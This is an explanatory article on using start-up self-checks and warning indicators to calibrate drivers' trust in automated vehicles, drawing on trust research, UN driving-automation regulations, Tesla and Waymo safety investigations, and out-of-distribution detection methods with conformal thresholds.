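# Using warning indicators and start-up self-checks to calibrate user trust in autonomous systems

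## Trust, reliance and the limits of autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can act with little or no human supervision, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or an aircraft autopilot. Many still have a person responsible for them, who decides when to switch the system on, how closely to watch it and when to take over. Those decisions depend partly on how much the person trusts the system. That trust can easily be too high or too low, because what the system can do changes with the conditions, often without any visible sign. Designers can show users these changes with a start-up self-check, a series of tests that the system runs on itself before operation and reports to the user. They can also add a warning indicator, a light, sound or message that comes on during operation when the system meets conditions it handles badly.

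A car that steers by camera is travelling along a country road in winter when snow starts to settle. The snow covers the lane markings, which the software needs to place the car, but the dashboard does not change. The driver can still tell where the road goes from the hedges and the tracks of the car ahead. However, the driver has been watching the road a little less closely than someone steering by hand would, which may have been harmless while the markings were visible.

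Snow makes it harder for autonomous vehicles to detect lanes and other vehicles. *SnowyLane* (2025), which introduces a large image dataset for training and testing lane detection on snow-covered roads, notes that snow can severely affect this task and that earlier bad-weather datasets covered rain or fog but not snow. Falling snow also interferes with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, by returning false echoes, hiding objects and weakening the signal. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) cites an evaluation in which vehicle detection by lidar dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow. It also points out that the evaluation pooled four datasets recorded with different sensors, so some of the drop may come from the hardware and the figure is only a rough guide.

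Similar crashes have happened in glare and airborne dust. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the software either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA wrote in a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the car, or may not have known that they were responsible for stepping in. This explanation fits the driver in the snow quite well, though it is still an investigator's suspicion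 and not yet a finding.

### Trust and calibration

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both uncertainty and vulnerability matter, because a passenger who knew exactly what the car would do next, or who could not be hurt, would not need to trust it.

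Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, lies above the line. Trust that falls short of capability lies below it, and they call this distrust, though many others call it undertrust.

A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in a particular situation, so Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large fall in capability produces only a small fall in trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment. For example, a driver might always rate the car seven out of ten, which is its true average. The driver then trusts it too little on a clear motorway in June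 and far too much on a snowy road. Warning indicators exist largely to supply temporal specificity, which the driver's long experience with the car cannot provide.

On a stricter reading of calibration, which Benk and Sokol (2026) describe as the usual standard in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this standard, a driver who refuses to let the car steer in snow because they dislike all automation is right by luck, since they would also refuse in clear summer weather.

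Benk and Sokol also argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration well past the industrial settings it came from. Calibration assumes that someone can say whether the system's output was correct, that the standard for correctness doesn't change, and that the options are known in advance. Medical or legal advice from a language model may meet none of these conditions. Keeping a car in its lane mostly meets all of them, since observers can check whether the car stayed in the lane, so the objection has little force there. It has more force when the question is whether the driver should have set out in a snowstorm at all. No indicator of the car's abilities can settle that, because the answer also depends on why the journey matters and what else the driver could have done.

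### From attitude to behaviour

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do a task instead of doing it oneself or checking its work. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation fully and still do the job by hand because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a driver worn out after six hours at the wheel may let the car steer without trusting it much. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance independently of trust, which is one reason why inferring trust from behaviour is risky.

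The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the automation properly or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust tends to produce disuse, but people can also misuse automation without overtrusting it, as the tired driver above does.

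Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. If a maker tried to solve the snow case with a warning that comes on at the first flake, some drivers would stop using the system, or start ignoring the warning, for the whole winter.

People also respond to the warning system itself, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two such responses, compliance and reliance. Its example is a simplified cockpit light that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts when the light comes on is complying, and one who flies on as normal because the light is off is relying. "Reliance" also means letting the automation do the work, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second response. The driver in the snow relies in both senses, letting the car steer and taking the blank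 dashboard as evidence that this is still fine.

False alarms can affect both how readily people respond to a system's warnings (compliance) and how far they relax when it gives none (reliance). *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) describes an experiment in which people searched a visual display with the help of an alerting aid. Their compliance depended on how often alerts were true and hardly at all on how often silence was justified, while their reliance depended on both. False alarms therefore reduced compliance and also changed reliance, whereas misses, where a problem arises and no warning comes, affected mainly reliance. The experimenters concluded that compliance and reliance are separate but related forms of trust. One laboratory search task cannot show how large these effects would be in a car, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that false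 alarms affect only compliance.

### Why learned systems make this harder

Engineers have long told operators about the limits of machines, and for conventional machines this is manageable. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give two reasons. First, the physical parts are built for a known range of conditions, such as temperature, and a simple sensor can detect when the machine has left that range. Second, the operator understands the working environment in broadly the same way as the designers did, and so can often spot trouble without any sensor.

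The limits of a system built on machine learning may be neither measurable with a simple sensor nor obvious to a person, because the model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that an object-detection model labelled as a bus. A thermometer would not have flagged that scene, and a passer-by would not have found it difficult. They also warn against the opposite assumption, that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, must be equally hard for the model. A driver's own sense of difficulty is therefore a poor guide to the car's abilities and can lead the driver to overestimate or underestimate them.

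In 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to recognise her. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, lost its information about her path each time, and gave no warning to the distracted safety driver.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its maker declares it is designed to work. The engineering body SAE, in its standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls this the operational design domain and includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The generalisation range is the range of inputs on which the trained model still performs acceptably. It depends on the model rather than on what the maker declares, and nobody knows its full extent.

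Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for European roads to show how a system's declared domain, its training data and what it has learned can differ. A Chinese sign is outside the declared domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but may have appeared in so few training images that the model never learned it. A third sign may have appeared often enough in the data, yet the model may still not have learned it because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score at the expense of that sign. Only the Chinese sign would look out of place to a driver.

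Snow can be inside or outside a car's declared operating domain. If the manual excludes heavy snow, a car in heavy snow has left its domain, and the system needs to detect the snow and tell the driver. If the manual allows light snow but the training data contained little of it, the car may be failing inside its declared domain, and even a driver who has read the whole manual has no reason to take over. Loose public claims also make it hard to tell what the declared domain is. In its letter, NHTSA cites a Tesla post stating that its system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks the company whether this is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

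Testing a model until its range is known would take too long, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. The standard for catastrophic failures in airliners is about one per billion hours, so meeting it through testing alone would take around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than a century. Makers of conventional systems can rely on far less testing because they understand in near-complete detail why the design works. Neural networks have millions or billions of weights set by training, so their makers lack that understanding.

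Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to guard the learned component with simpler, well-understood ones. They concede that this is difficult in cars, because a guard that has to perceive the road usually needs machine learning too. Warnings have the same problem, because a device that detects when the camera's view has become unfamiliar is often itself a learned model that generalises only over a limited range of inputs.

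### A check before the journey and a warning during it

Hodge and colleagues list several ways a model's inputs can drift from its training data. One is a fault in the system, such as a blurred camera or a loose, vibrating mounting. Another is a change in the surroundings, such as more rain or fog than the designers expected. Both change the mix of inputs reaching the model but not the right answer for a given scene, and both may degrade the model's output equally. They need different remedies, though, because many faults are present before the journey starts, while most weather problems arise during it.

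Suppose the car from the opening example leaves a garage with clean lenses, a working camera heater and a computer that passes its internal tests. The start-up self-check correctly finds no faults. Forty kilometres later, it begins to snow. The self-check result is still accurate, but it covers only the condition of the car, not the conditions on the road. Only a warning during operation can now alert the driver, and it must come early enough to be useful. In March, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis of whether Tesla's system can detect the degradation and alert the driver in sufficient time. In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has between the alert and the system switching itself off.

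Suppose a car's camera heater fails overnight. On a dry morning the images look normal, so software that monitors for unfamiliar conditions detects nothing unusual. The fault becomes apparent only when snow sticks to the lens, while the car is moving at speed and the driver's attention is elsewhere. A start-up check could have found the fault in the garage, where it would only have delayed the departure.

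The start-up check also tests whether the warning system works, which the system cannot reliably do for itself during the drive. If the detection software has crashed or the dashboard light has burnt out, the driver sees a blank dashboard, just as they would on a clear road. Drivers can reasonably rely on the absence of a warning only if a hazard would have triggered one, and the natural time to test this is before departure.

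The division is not exact. Ice that builds up on a lens halfway through the journey is a fault in the car caused by the weather, and the running warning has to cover it because the start-up check has already finished. Passing the check can also mislead the driver. A green message in the garage shows that the heaters, lenses and processors work, but a driver may easily take it to mean that the car can handle whatever road comes next, and so trust the car more in the snow than they would have with no check at all.

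## Listing the limits the system must report

Before designing start-up checks or warnings, the maker needs an inventory of everything that can make the system perform badly. A check can only find faults that its designers thought to test for, and a warning can only come on for conditions that the software can recognise. Each entry should record whether the system can detect the limit, how early, and what the user should then do. The inventory should also include limits that the system cannot detect, because it will not warn the user when they occur.

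### Four kinds of limit

Some limits are component faults, where a part has broken, come loose or had its view blocked, like the camera heater that failed overnight. Others are conditions outside the car's declared operating range, such as heavy snow when the manual allows only light snow. A third kind is an input unlike the training data, such as the street art that a model labelled as a bus. The last kind is a task that the system often gets wrong even though the maker allows it and the training data contained plenty of examples.

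Each kind of limit needs its own means of detection. Engineers can usually find a fault by testing the part, and they can often measure an operating condition with a simple sensor or look it up on a map. Spotting an unfamiliar input takes software that compares the scene with the training data. These methods don't help much when the car does a familiar task badly, since every part works, the conditions are allowed and the scene looks ordinary. The maker learns about these weaknesses mainly from test results and incident reports, and must then link them to something the car can recognise, such as a type of junction.

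One cause can produce several entries. Snow on the lens is a component fault, while snow on the road may be an excluded condition or an unfamiliar input, depending on the manual and the training data. The lens and the road need separate entries because the driver can clear snow only from the lens.

### Boundaries under UN Regulation 171

Makers of driver-assistance systems already have to compile much of this inventory to get approval under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. It defines a "system boundary" as a measurable or verifiable limit that the maker sets on the system's assistance, or a condition that affects the system's ability to work as intended. The original text, described here, took effect on 22 September 2024. It reserves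 space for later rules on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres the system starts itself, so makers need to work from the current amended version.

While the system is on, it must aim to detect its boundaries. If it identifies that it has exceeded one, it must go into stand-by, notify the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a way the driver can manage. If it identifies that a boundary is approaching, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". The regulation does not specify this lead time in seconds; the manufacturer describes its strategy for notifying the driver, and the approval authority assesses it.

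UNECE uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet, and "shall aim to" for those that it should generally meet but may sometimes miss. Detecting boundaries is a "shall aim to" requirement, and UNECE accepts in the introduction that a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions.

The maker must therefore state which boundaries the system can detect and how. It must also document every declared boundary that the system cannot detect, and explain to the authority why this does not make the system unsafe. The easiest justification is that the driver is watching the road, but a maker that relies on this should have evidence that drivers notice the particular limit in time. Drivers may well notice snow covering the lane markings, but they have little chance of noticing that the car's map is a year old. The regulation also warns that the better a system is,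 the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it, and Ryan and McDermid pointed out that drivers are poor judges of what is difficult for a learned system.

Makers must document undetectable boundaries only if they have declared those boundaries. They cannot declare limits that nobody has discovered, so the duty will not cover many unfamiliar inputs. It can also fail to cover familiar tasks that the system does badly. For example, makers must declare the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle on a bend. UNECE treats the system as having such a capability if it behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. A system could fail one test in ten and still qualify, and a driver who met the same failure on the road would not have crossed any declared boundary.

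An appendix to the regulation gives a starting list of things that may limit a system. It covers the type, surface and shape of the road, lane markings, roadworks, congestion, weather, temperature, light and other road users. A second appendix has a table of road events, including toll stations, lane endings and long-term construction zones. For each event, the manufacturer states whether it is a system boundary and whether the system cannot respond, can respond once it detects the event, or can give an early warning. The table is close to the inventory described above, but it has no column for what the driver should do.

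### Active, passive and inactive modes

Once the driver switches a system on, it is either active, helping to steer and control speed, or in stand-by. UNECE divides stand-by into two modes. In passive mode, the system assesses that it is within its boundaries and nothing prevents it from becoming active. In inactive mode, it assesses that it is outside its boundaries, or another precondition for becoming active is not met, for example because a seat belt is unfastened.

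Suppose a manufacturer has excluded heavy rain from its system's operating conditions. When a downpour starts, the system should detect it, notify the driver and switch from active to inactive. Once the rain eases, it can become passive. Inactive and passive are both stand-by modes, but the system is ready to help only when passive. The regulation's list of what drivers must be told includes only "stand-by" and "active". An inventory should record which stand-by mode applies, so that designers can decide whether to show the difference.

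These modes depend on the system's own assessment, which can be wrong. If the software fails to detect the rain, the system stays active, so "active" on the display means only that the system has not detected a problem.

Rain that hovers around the limit could make the system start and stop every few seconds. The regulation requires makers to prevent this but lets them choose how. A common solution is to use two limits. For example, the system might stop helping when rain exceeds 10 millimetres an hour and become available again only after the rain has stayed below 6 millimetres an hour for two minutes.

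UNECE requires an active system to detect faults that affect safe operation, including blocked or misaligned sensors. If a fault affects the whole system, the system must end its assistance safely, switch off and show at least a visual warning. If only some features have failed, the others may continue, provided the driver can easily see which ones still work. A driver who later tries to switch on a faulty system must get a notice that it is unavailable.

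### A worked inventory

The table below covers six limits of an imaginary driver-assistance system on a motorway. A real manufacturer would need many more rows and would fill them in from its own tests.

| Limit | Kind | Can the system detect it? | How early? | What should the driver do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | Component fault | Yes, once dirt or ice hides enough of the view | Before departure if the lens is already dirty, otherwise as the view deteriorates | Take over, stop somewhere safe and clean the lens |
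| Heavy rain | Declared condition exceeded | Yes, with a rain sensor | Minutes ahead with a weather feed, otherwise when the rain arrives | Prepare to steer, and take over when assistance ends |
| Missing lane markings | Declared condition exceeded | Yes, when the camera finds no lines | About 2 seconds, from 60 metres away | Steer immediately |
| Roadworks | Familiar task done badly | Usually, from signs, cones or a list of planned works | About 5 seconds from a sign 150 metres away, or about a minute from a listing 2 kilometres ahead | Take over before the first cone |
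| Unusual vehicle, such as a lorry carrying a boat | Unfamiliar input | Not reliably | Possibly never | Keep watching, and brake without waiting for a warning |
| Map out of date | Component fault | Partly, from the map's date or a mismatch with the camera | Before departure from the date, otherwise when the mismatch appears | Update the map before leaving, and take over if the car follows the old layout |

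The warning time is the distance at which the system recognises the limit divided by the car's speed. At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a sign recognised 150 metres away gives just under five seconds. Any time the software takes to confirm the detection reduces that. Makers should also allow for ageing sensors, as UNECE does by defining detection range as the distance at which a system reliably recognises an object after allowing for wear over the vehicle's life. If wear cuts the range to 100 metres, the driver has just over three seconds.

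Two seconds is very little time to take over when the lane markings run out. The maker could mark the affected stretches on the map to inform the driver earlier. It could also let the car follow other cues for a while, such as road edges or kerbs. Under the regulation, makers are to declare which of these cues the system uses. If the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to drift over a line without the driver steering, the system must avoid suddenly dropping its steering support and must give a visual warning together with a sound or vibration.

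The roadworks row could have gone under a different heading. If the maker excluded roadworks from the operating domain, they would be a declared condition, and the system would have to notify the driver and stop helping once it identified them. Here the maker allows them, although tests show that the car follows temporary lanes poorly. The inventory should include this weakness even though the regulation may not require a warning.

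The unusual vehicle is one example of a class of things that nobody can list in full. Until the maker has shown that its detection software works on vehicles it was not tuned for, the safest entry in the list of limits is that the system cannot detect them.

Reports from vehicles on the road can add missing limits to the list, but mostly ones the system already detects. A UNECE regulation requires makers to report at least once a year how often their systems switched themselves off because of detected failures or exceeded boundaries, so these counts leave out undetected limits. The regulation's separate category of safety-critical occurrences includes only collisions in which someone needs medical help or an airbag or similar protection deploys. To learn about near misses, a maker would also have to look at complaints and at times when drivers took over without a warning from the system.

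### Rules for cars that do all the driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all of the driving on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries certify vehicles in different ways. Regulation 185 applies only in countries that have neither objected nor opted out, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

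For these systems, the inventory's action column often has to describe what the car does, because the person inside may not be watching the road. Some systems have a fallback user, who must be ready to take over on request, while others carry only passengers. The rules also rely less on fixed tests and more on audits of the maker's safety management, monitoring on the road and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. An inventory of limits would be a natural part of the safety case, since a maker can hardly show that a system handles its limits without saying what they are.

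The UN rules on automated driving systems require makers to give users clear guidance on how the system works and where its limits lie, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation. The FIA warns that a car's ability to drive itself does not guarantee that ordinary people will know how to use it safely. The rules also cover information during the journey. Shortly before the vote, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance on one of the clauses about this, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. They read the clause as requiring a continuous display with enough information for a user to take over, for example through ambient lighting, telltales or a change in dashboard colour.

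A car about to leave its operating domain can hand over to a fallback user if there is time. Otherwise it must bring itself to a safer state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the safety council later proposed wording, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would require the car to do this whenever there is too little time for a handover. This suggests they find the present wording unclear or too weak.

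Much of the detail will depend on official guidance still in draft. The UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One proposed passage would allow assessors to test a car inside its operating domain, at the boundary or outside it, so they could check rows of the inventory directly. Under another, a car could respond to instructions from people such as police officers by handing over to its fallback user, getting remote help or letting the officer drive.

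### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into closed sections of American freeways in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the entry ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

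The report states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It attributes the Bay Area cases to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so some of those cars may have recognised the construction zone and driven in anyway. The form has a space for any warning that can occur before the defect appears, which Waymo left blank.

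Passengers in a driverless car can do very little when it fails. SFist (2026) quotes a man who "felt utterly helpless" when his taxi drove through cones on a closed Bay Area freeway in May while police chased it. Even with a perfect warning light, he could only have asked for help. For a driverless car, the action column has to assign the response to the car itself or the company's remote staff.

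Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, by 29 June, had updated the software on all those that could drive themselves. According to NHTSA, the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and to allow more remote assistance. Planned roadworks are probably the easiest to handle, because the road authority knows about them in advance and the company can route its cars around them even if the cameras miss the signs.

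Waymo began to restore public freeway rides on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026), but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents and counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November.

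It is still unclear whether the cars recognised the closures in the autumn. According to Waymo, quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a car may "inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane". This describes what the car did but not what its software had detected. The difference matters for the inventory because the car could not have warned of a closure its software missed. In that case, Waymo needs better detection or outside information about closures. If the software recognised the closure but gave it too little weight, the car could have given a warning, and the fault lay in its decision.

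NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a separate recall of Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. An inventory that recorded only whether the system could detect floods would have made this limit look under control. The inventory should separately record what the car does after detecting a limit and whether tests have shown that response to be safe.

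The closures also show why an entry should stay in the inventory after a software update until the updated cars have met the condition often enough to show that they handle it. A good overall safety record is not enough to justify removing the entry either. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but closed lanes are too small a part of all driving to affect that figure much.

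Waymo temporarily narrowed its operating domain in response to both floods and closures. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for flooding, according to NHTSA (2026). After California's order, it paused freeway rides across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause replaces a limit based on lane closures, which the car may fail to detect, with a broader one that it can detect easily, since a map shows which roads are freeways. But passengers also lose the freeway trips on which no lane was closed.

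## Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Of the conditions in the inventory, unfamiliar inputs, such as the lorry carrying a boat, are the hardest to turn into a warning. Engineers try to catch them with an unfamiliar-input detector (researchers usually call it an out-of-distribution detector), which is software that scores how far an input is from the model's training data. When the score passes a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar. There are several ways to compute the score, and each misses different kinds of unfamiliar input.

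### Where the score comes from

The simplest check needs no machine learning. The maker turns each declared condition into a rule, and the software compares sensor readings with it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The check rejects a picture if, for example, the aircraft is more than three nautical miles from the runway or banking by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can verify such rules thoroughly, and running them takes almost no computing power. However, every rule needs data to check against. The runway model's declared domain also required clear daylight, which the experimenters could not check because their images came without weather records. The rules also miss any condition that nobody thought to declare.

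Another cheap signal is the model's own confidence. Most image classifiers compute a raw score for each category they know and then convert these scores into shares that add up to 100%. If $z_k$ is the raw score for category $k$, its share is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs still has to divide 100% between them when the picture shows a frog. If the frog gets a raw score of 8 for cat and 2 for dog, the softmax formula converts these scores to 99.8% for "cat". That figure means only that the picture fits "cat" much better than "dog". The formula doesn't measure whether the picture fits either class well, so a model can be highly confident about an image that belongs to neither.

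Low confidence is still a useful sign of trouble, and it needs no extra computation because the model already produces a confidence score. But it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes confidently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even though the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

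Those internal features can provide a score of their own. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed measuring how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. The developer averages the features of each category to find its centre, and measures how much the features normally vary around the centres. The score for a new input $x$ is then

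$$M(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the input's list of features and $\mu_c$ is the centre of category $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, measured in units of normal variation. Its square root is called the Mahalanobis distance.

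For example, if one feature typically varies by 2 units around the centre and a second, unrelated feature by only 0.5, an input 3 units off in the first is 1.5 typical variations away, which is unremarkable. An input 3 units off in the second is 6 typical variations away, which is very odd, although both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the centre.

This method adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and training data sorted into categories. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that there are usually too few examples to estimate a separate table of variation for each category, so the method uses one table for all of them. Its biggest weakness is that it can miss anything the features don't capture. A network trained to find lane lines is unlikely to have features that respond to a boat on a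 lorry, so the boat may barely change the score.

Developers can also train several models and compare their answers. The training data lead the models to similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers can differ more on unfamiliar ones. Three models need roughly three times the computation of one. Developers can use less computation by instead switching off random parts of a single network and measuring how much its answer changes, a method listed in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

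Disagreement between models doesn't reveal mistakes they all make, and models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared the outputs of three models trained to control a surgical robot. Disagreement between the models revealed 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 cases in which the needle slipped in the robot's grip. It detected 32.2% of failures across all the tasks.

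### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Every score needs a cut-off, and conformal calibration is a way to choose one with a known false-alarm rate. The maker collects familiar inputs that played no part in training, computes their scores and sorts them from smallest to largest. For $n$ scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the *Gentle Introduction* sets the threshold at the score with rank

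$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and a target of 5%, this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. The system flags any input that scores higher.

The 999 scores leave 1,000 places where a new score could fall: below the smallest, between two neighbours or above the largest. If the new input is familiar in the same way as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to fall in any of them. Fifty of these places lie above the 950th score, so the chance of a false flag is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

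The 5% limit on false flags holds only if new inputs from familiar conditions resemble the calibration set. A maker that calibrates in July will get more than 5% false flags at dusk in December, even on roads the model handles well. The calibration inputs should also come from many different drives, since 999 consecutive frames cover only about 33 seconds of driving.

Even when the assumption holds, the 5% rate is an average. If a fifth of driving happens at night, the rate could be 2% by day and 17% by night. The maker can fix this by calibrating day and night separately, if it has enough scores for each.

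Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the maker might have drawn. The maker has only one set, and an unlucky one will give too many false flags for as long as the threshold stays in use. With 999 scores the problem is limited, because the true rate of false flags will fall between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of cases. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter thresholds that hold for nearly every calibration set, though these can make the detector less sensitive.

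Conformal calibration does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would still meet the 5% false-alarm target, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

### From single frames to a stable warning

At 30 frames a second, a car processes 108,000 video frames an hour. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 5,400 of them, or three every two seconds. A warning light wired directly to this detector would keep flickering even on a clear road.

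Raising the threshold is not enough to fix this. One false flag an hour would require a target false-flag rate of one in 108,000, and the ranking method would then need at least 107,999 calibration scores. The threshold would also be so high that many unfamiliar scenes would score below it and go unflagged.

A better approach is to combine scores over time, since a real change in conditions usually lasts for many frames. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) adds up the scores in a sliding window covering only the most recent steps of a robot's task. Compared with judging each step alone, the window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up every score since the start of the task worked less well. Failed attempts tend to last longer and so build up larger totals, so the alarm often came only after an attempt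 had gone on for a long time.

In a car, the warning should be steadily on or off, and two limits can achieve this as they did for heavy rain. For example, the warning might come on when at least 45 of the last 60 frames exceed the threshold, and go off when fewer than 10 do. Even if every frame exceeds the threshold from the moment the lane markings vanish, the warning takes 1.5 seconds to appear, and a car at 110 km/h travels 46 metres in that time. The driver in the worked inventory had about two seconds' notice of missing lane markings, so this rule would leave about half a second.

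Low sun that causes a false flag in one frame will probably cause one in each of the next fifty. A run of 45 false flags in 60 frames can therefore occur, although it practically never would if frames were independent. For this reason, the maker has to measure false alarms for the finished warning, over whole drives.

One way to limit how many drives contain a false alarm is to calibrate the detector on whole drives. Huang and colleagues took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs of a task and ranked those peaks to set the alarm threshold. For a 5% target, the rank is (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold was the largest of the 19 peaks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates on the peak of each run. With 999 ordinary drives, a carmaker could use the 950th smallest peak, and about 5% of ordinary drives would then contain a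 false alarm. Someone who drives ten times a week would get one about every two weeks. Whether people would tolerate that, and how many missed detections are worth accepting to avoid it, depends on the users as much as on the detector.

The threshold can also change as the task goes on, as in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). A changing threshold suits a robot that repeats the same stages each time better than it suits a car, whose journeys have no fixed order of events.

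Other researchers look for the moment when the statistical behaviour of a stream of scores changes. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this method to a car's errors in predicting where other road users will go. It evaluates a detector by its worst-case average delay and the average time between false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports that stricter control of false alarms often means slower detection.

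Software can detect unfamiliar traffic by keeping a running total based on its prediction errors. For example, if errors average 1 in familiar traffic and 3 in unfamiliar traffic, the software can add the latest error minus 2 at each frame, and reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The total then stays near zero in familiar traffic and climbs by about 1 a frame in unfamiliar traffic. At 30 frames a second, it would take about a second to reach an alarm level of 30. An alarm level of 60 would take about two seconds to reach, but chance runs of bad predictions would trigger far fewer false alarms.

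### Recent results on robots and aircraft

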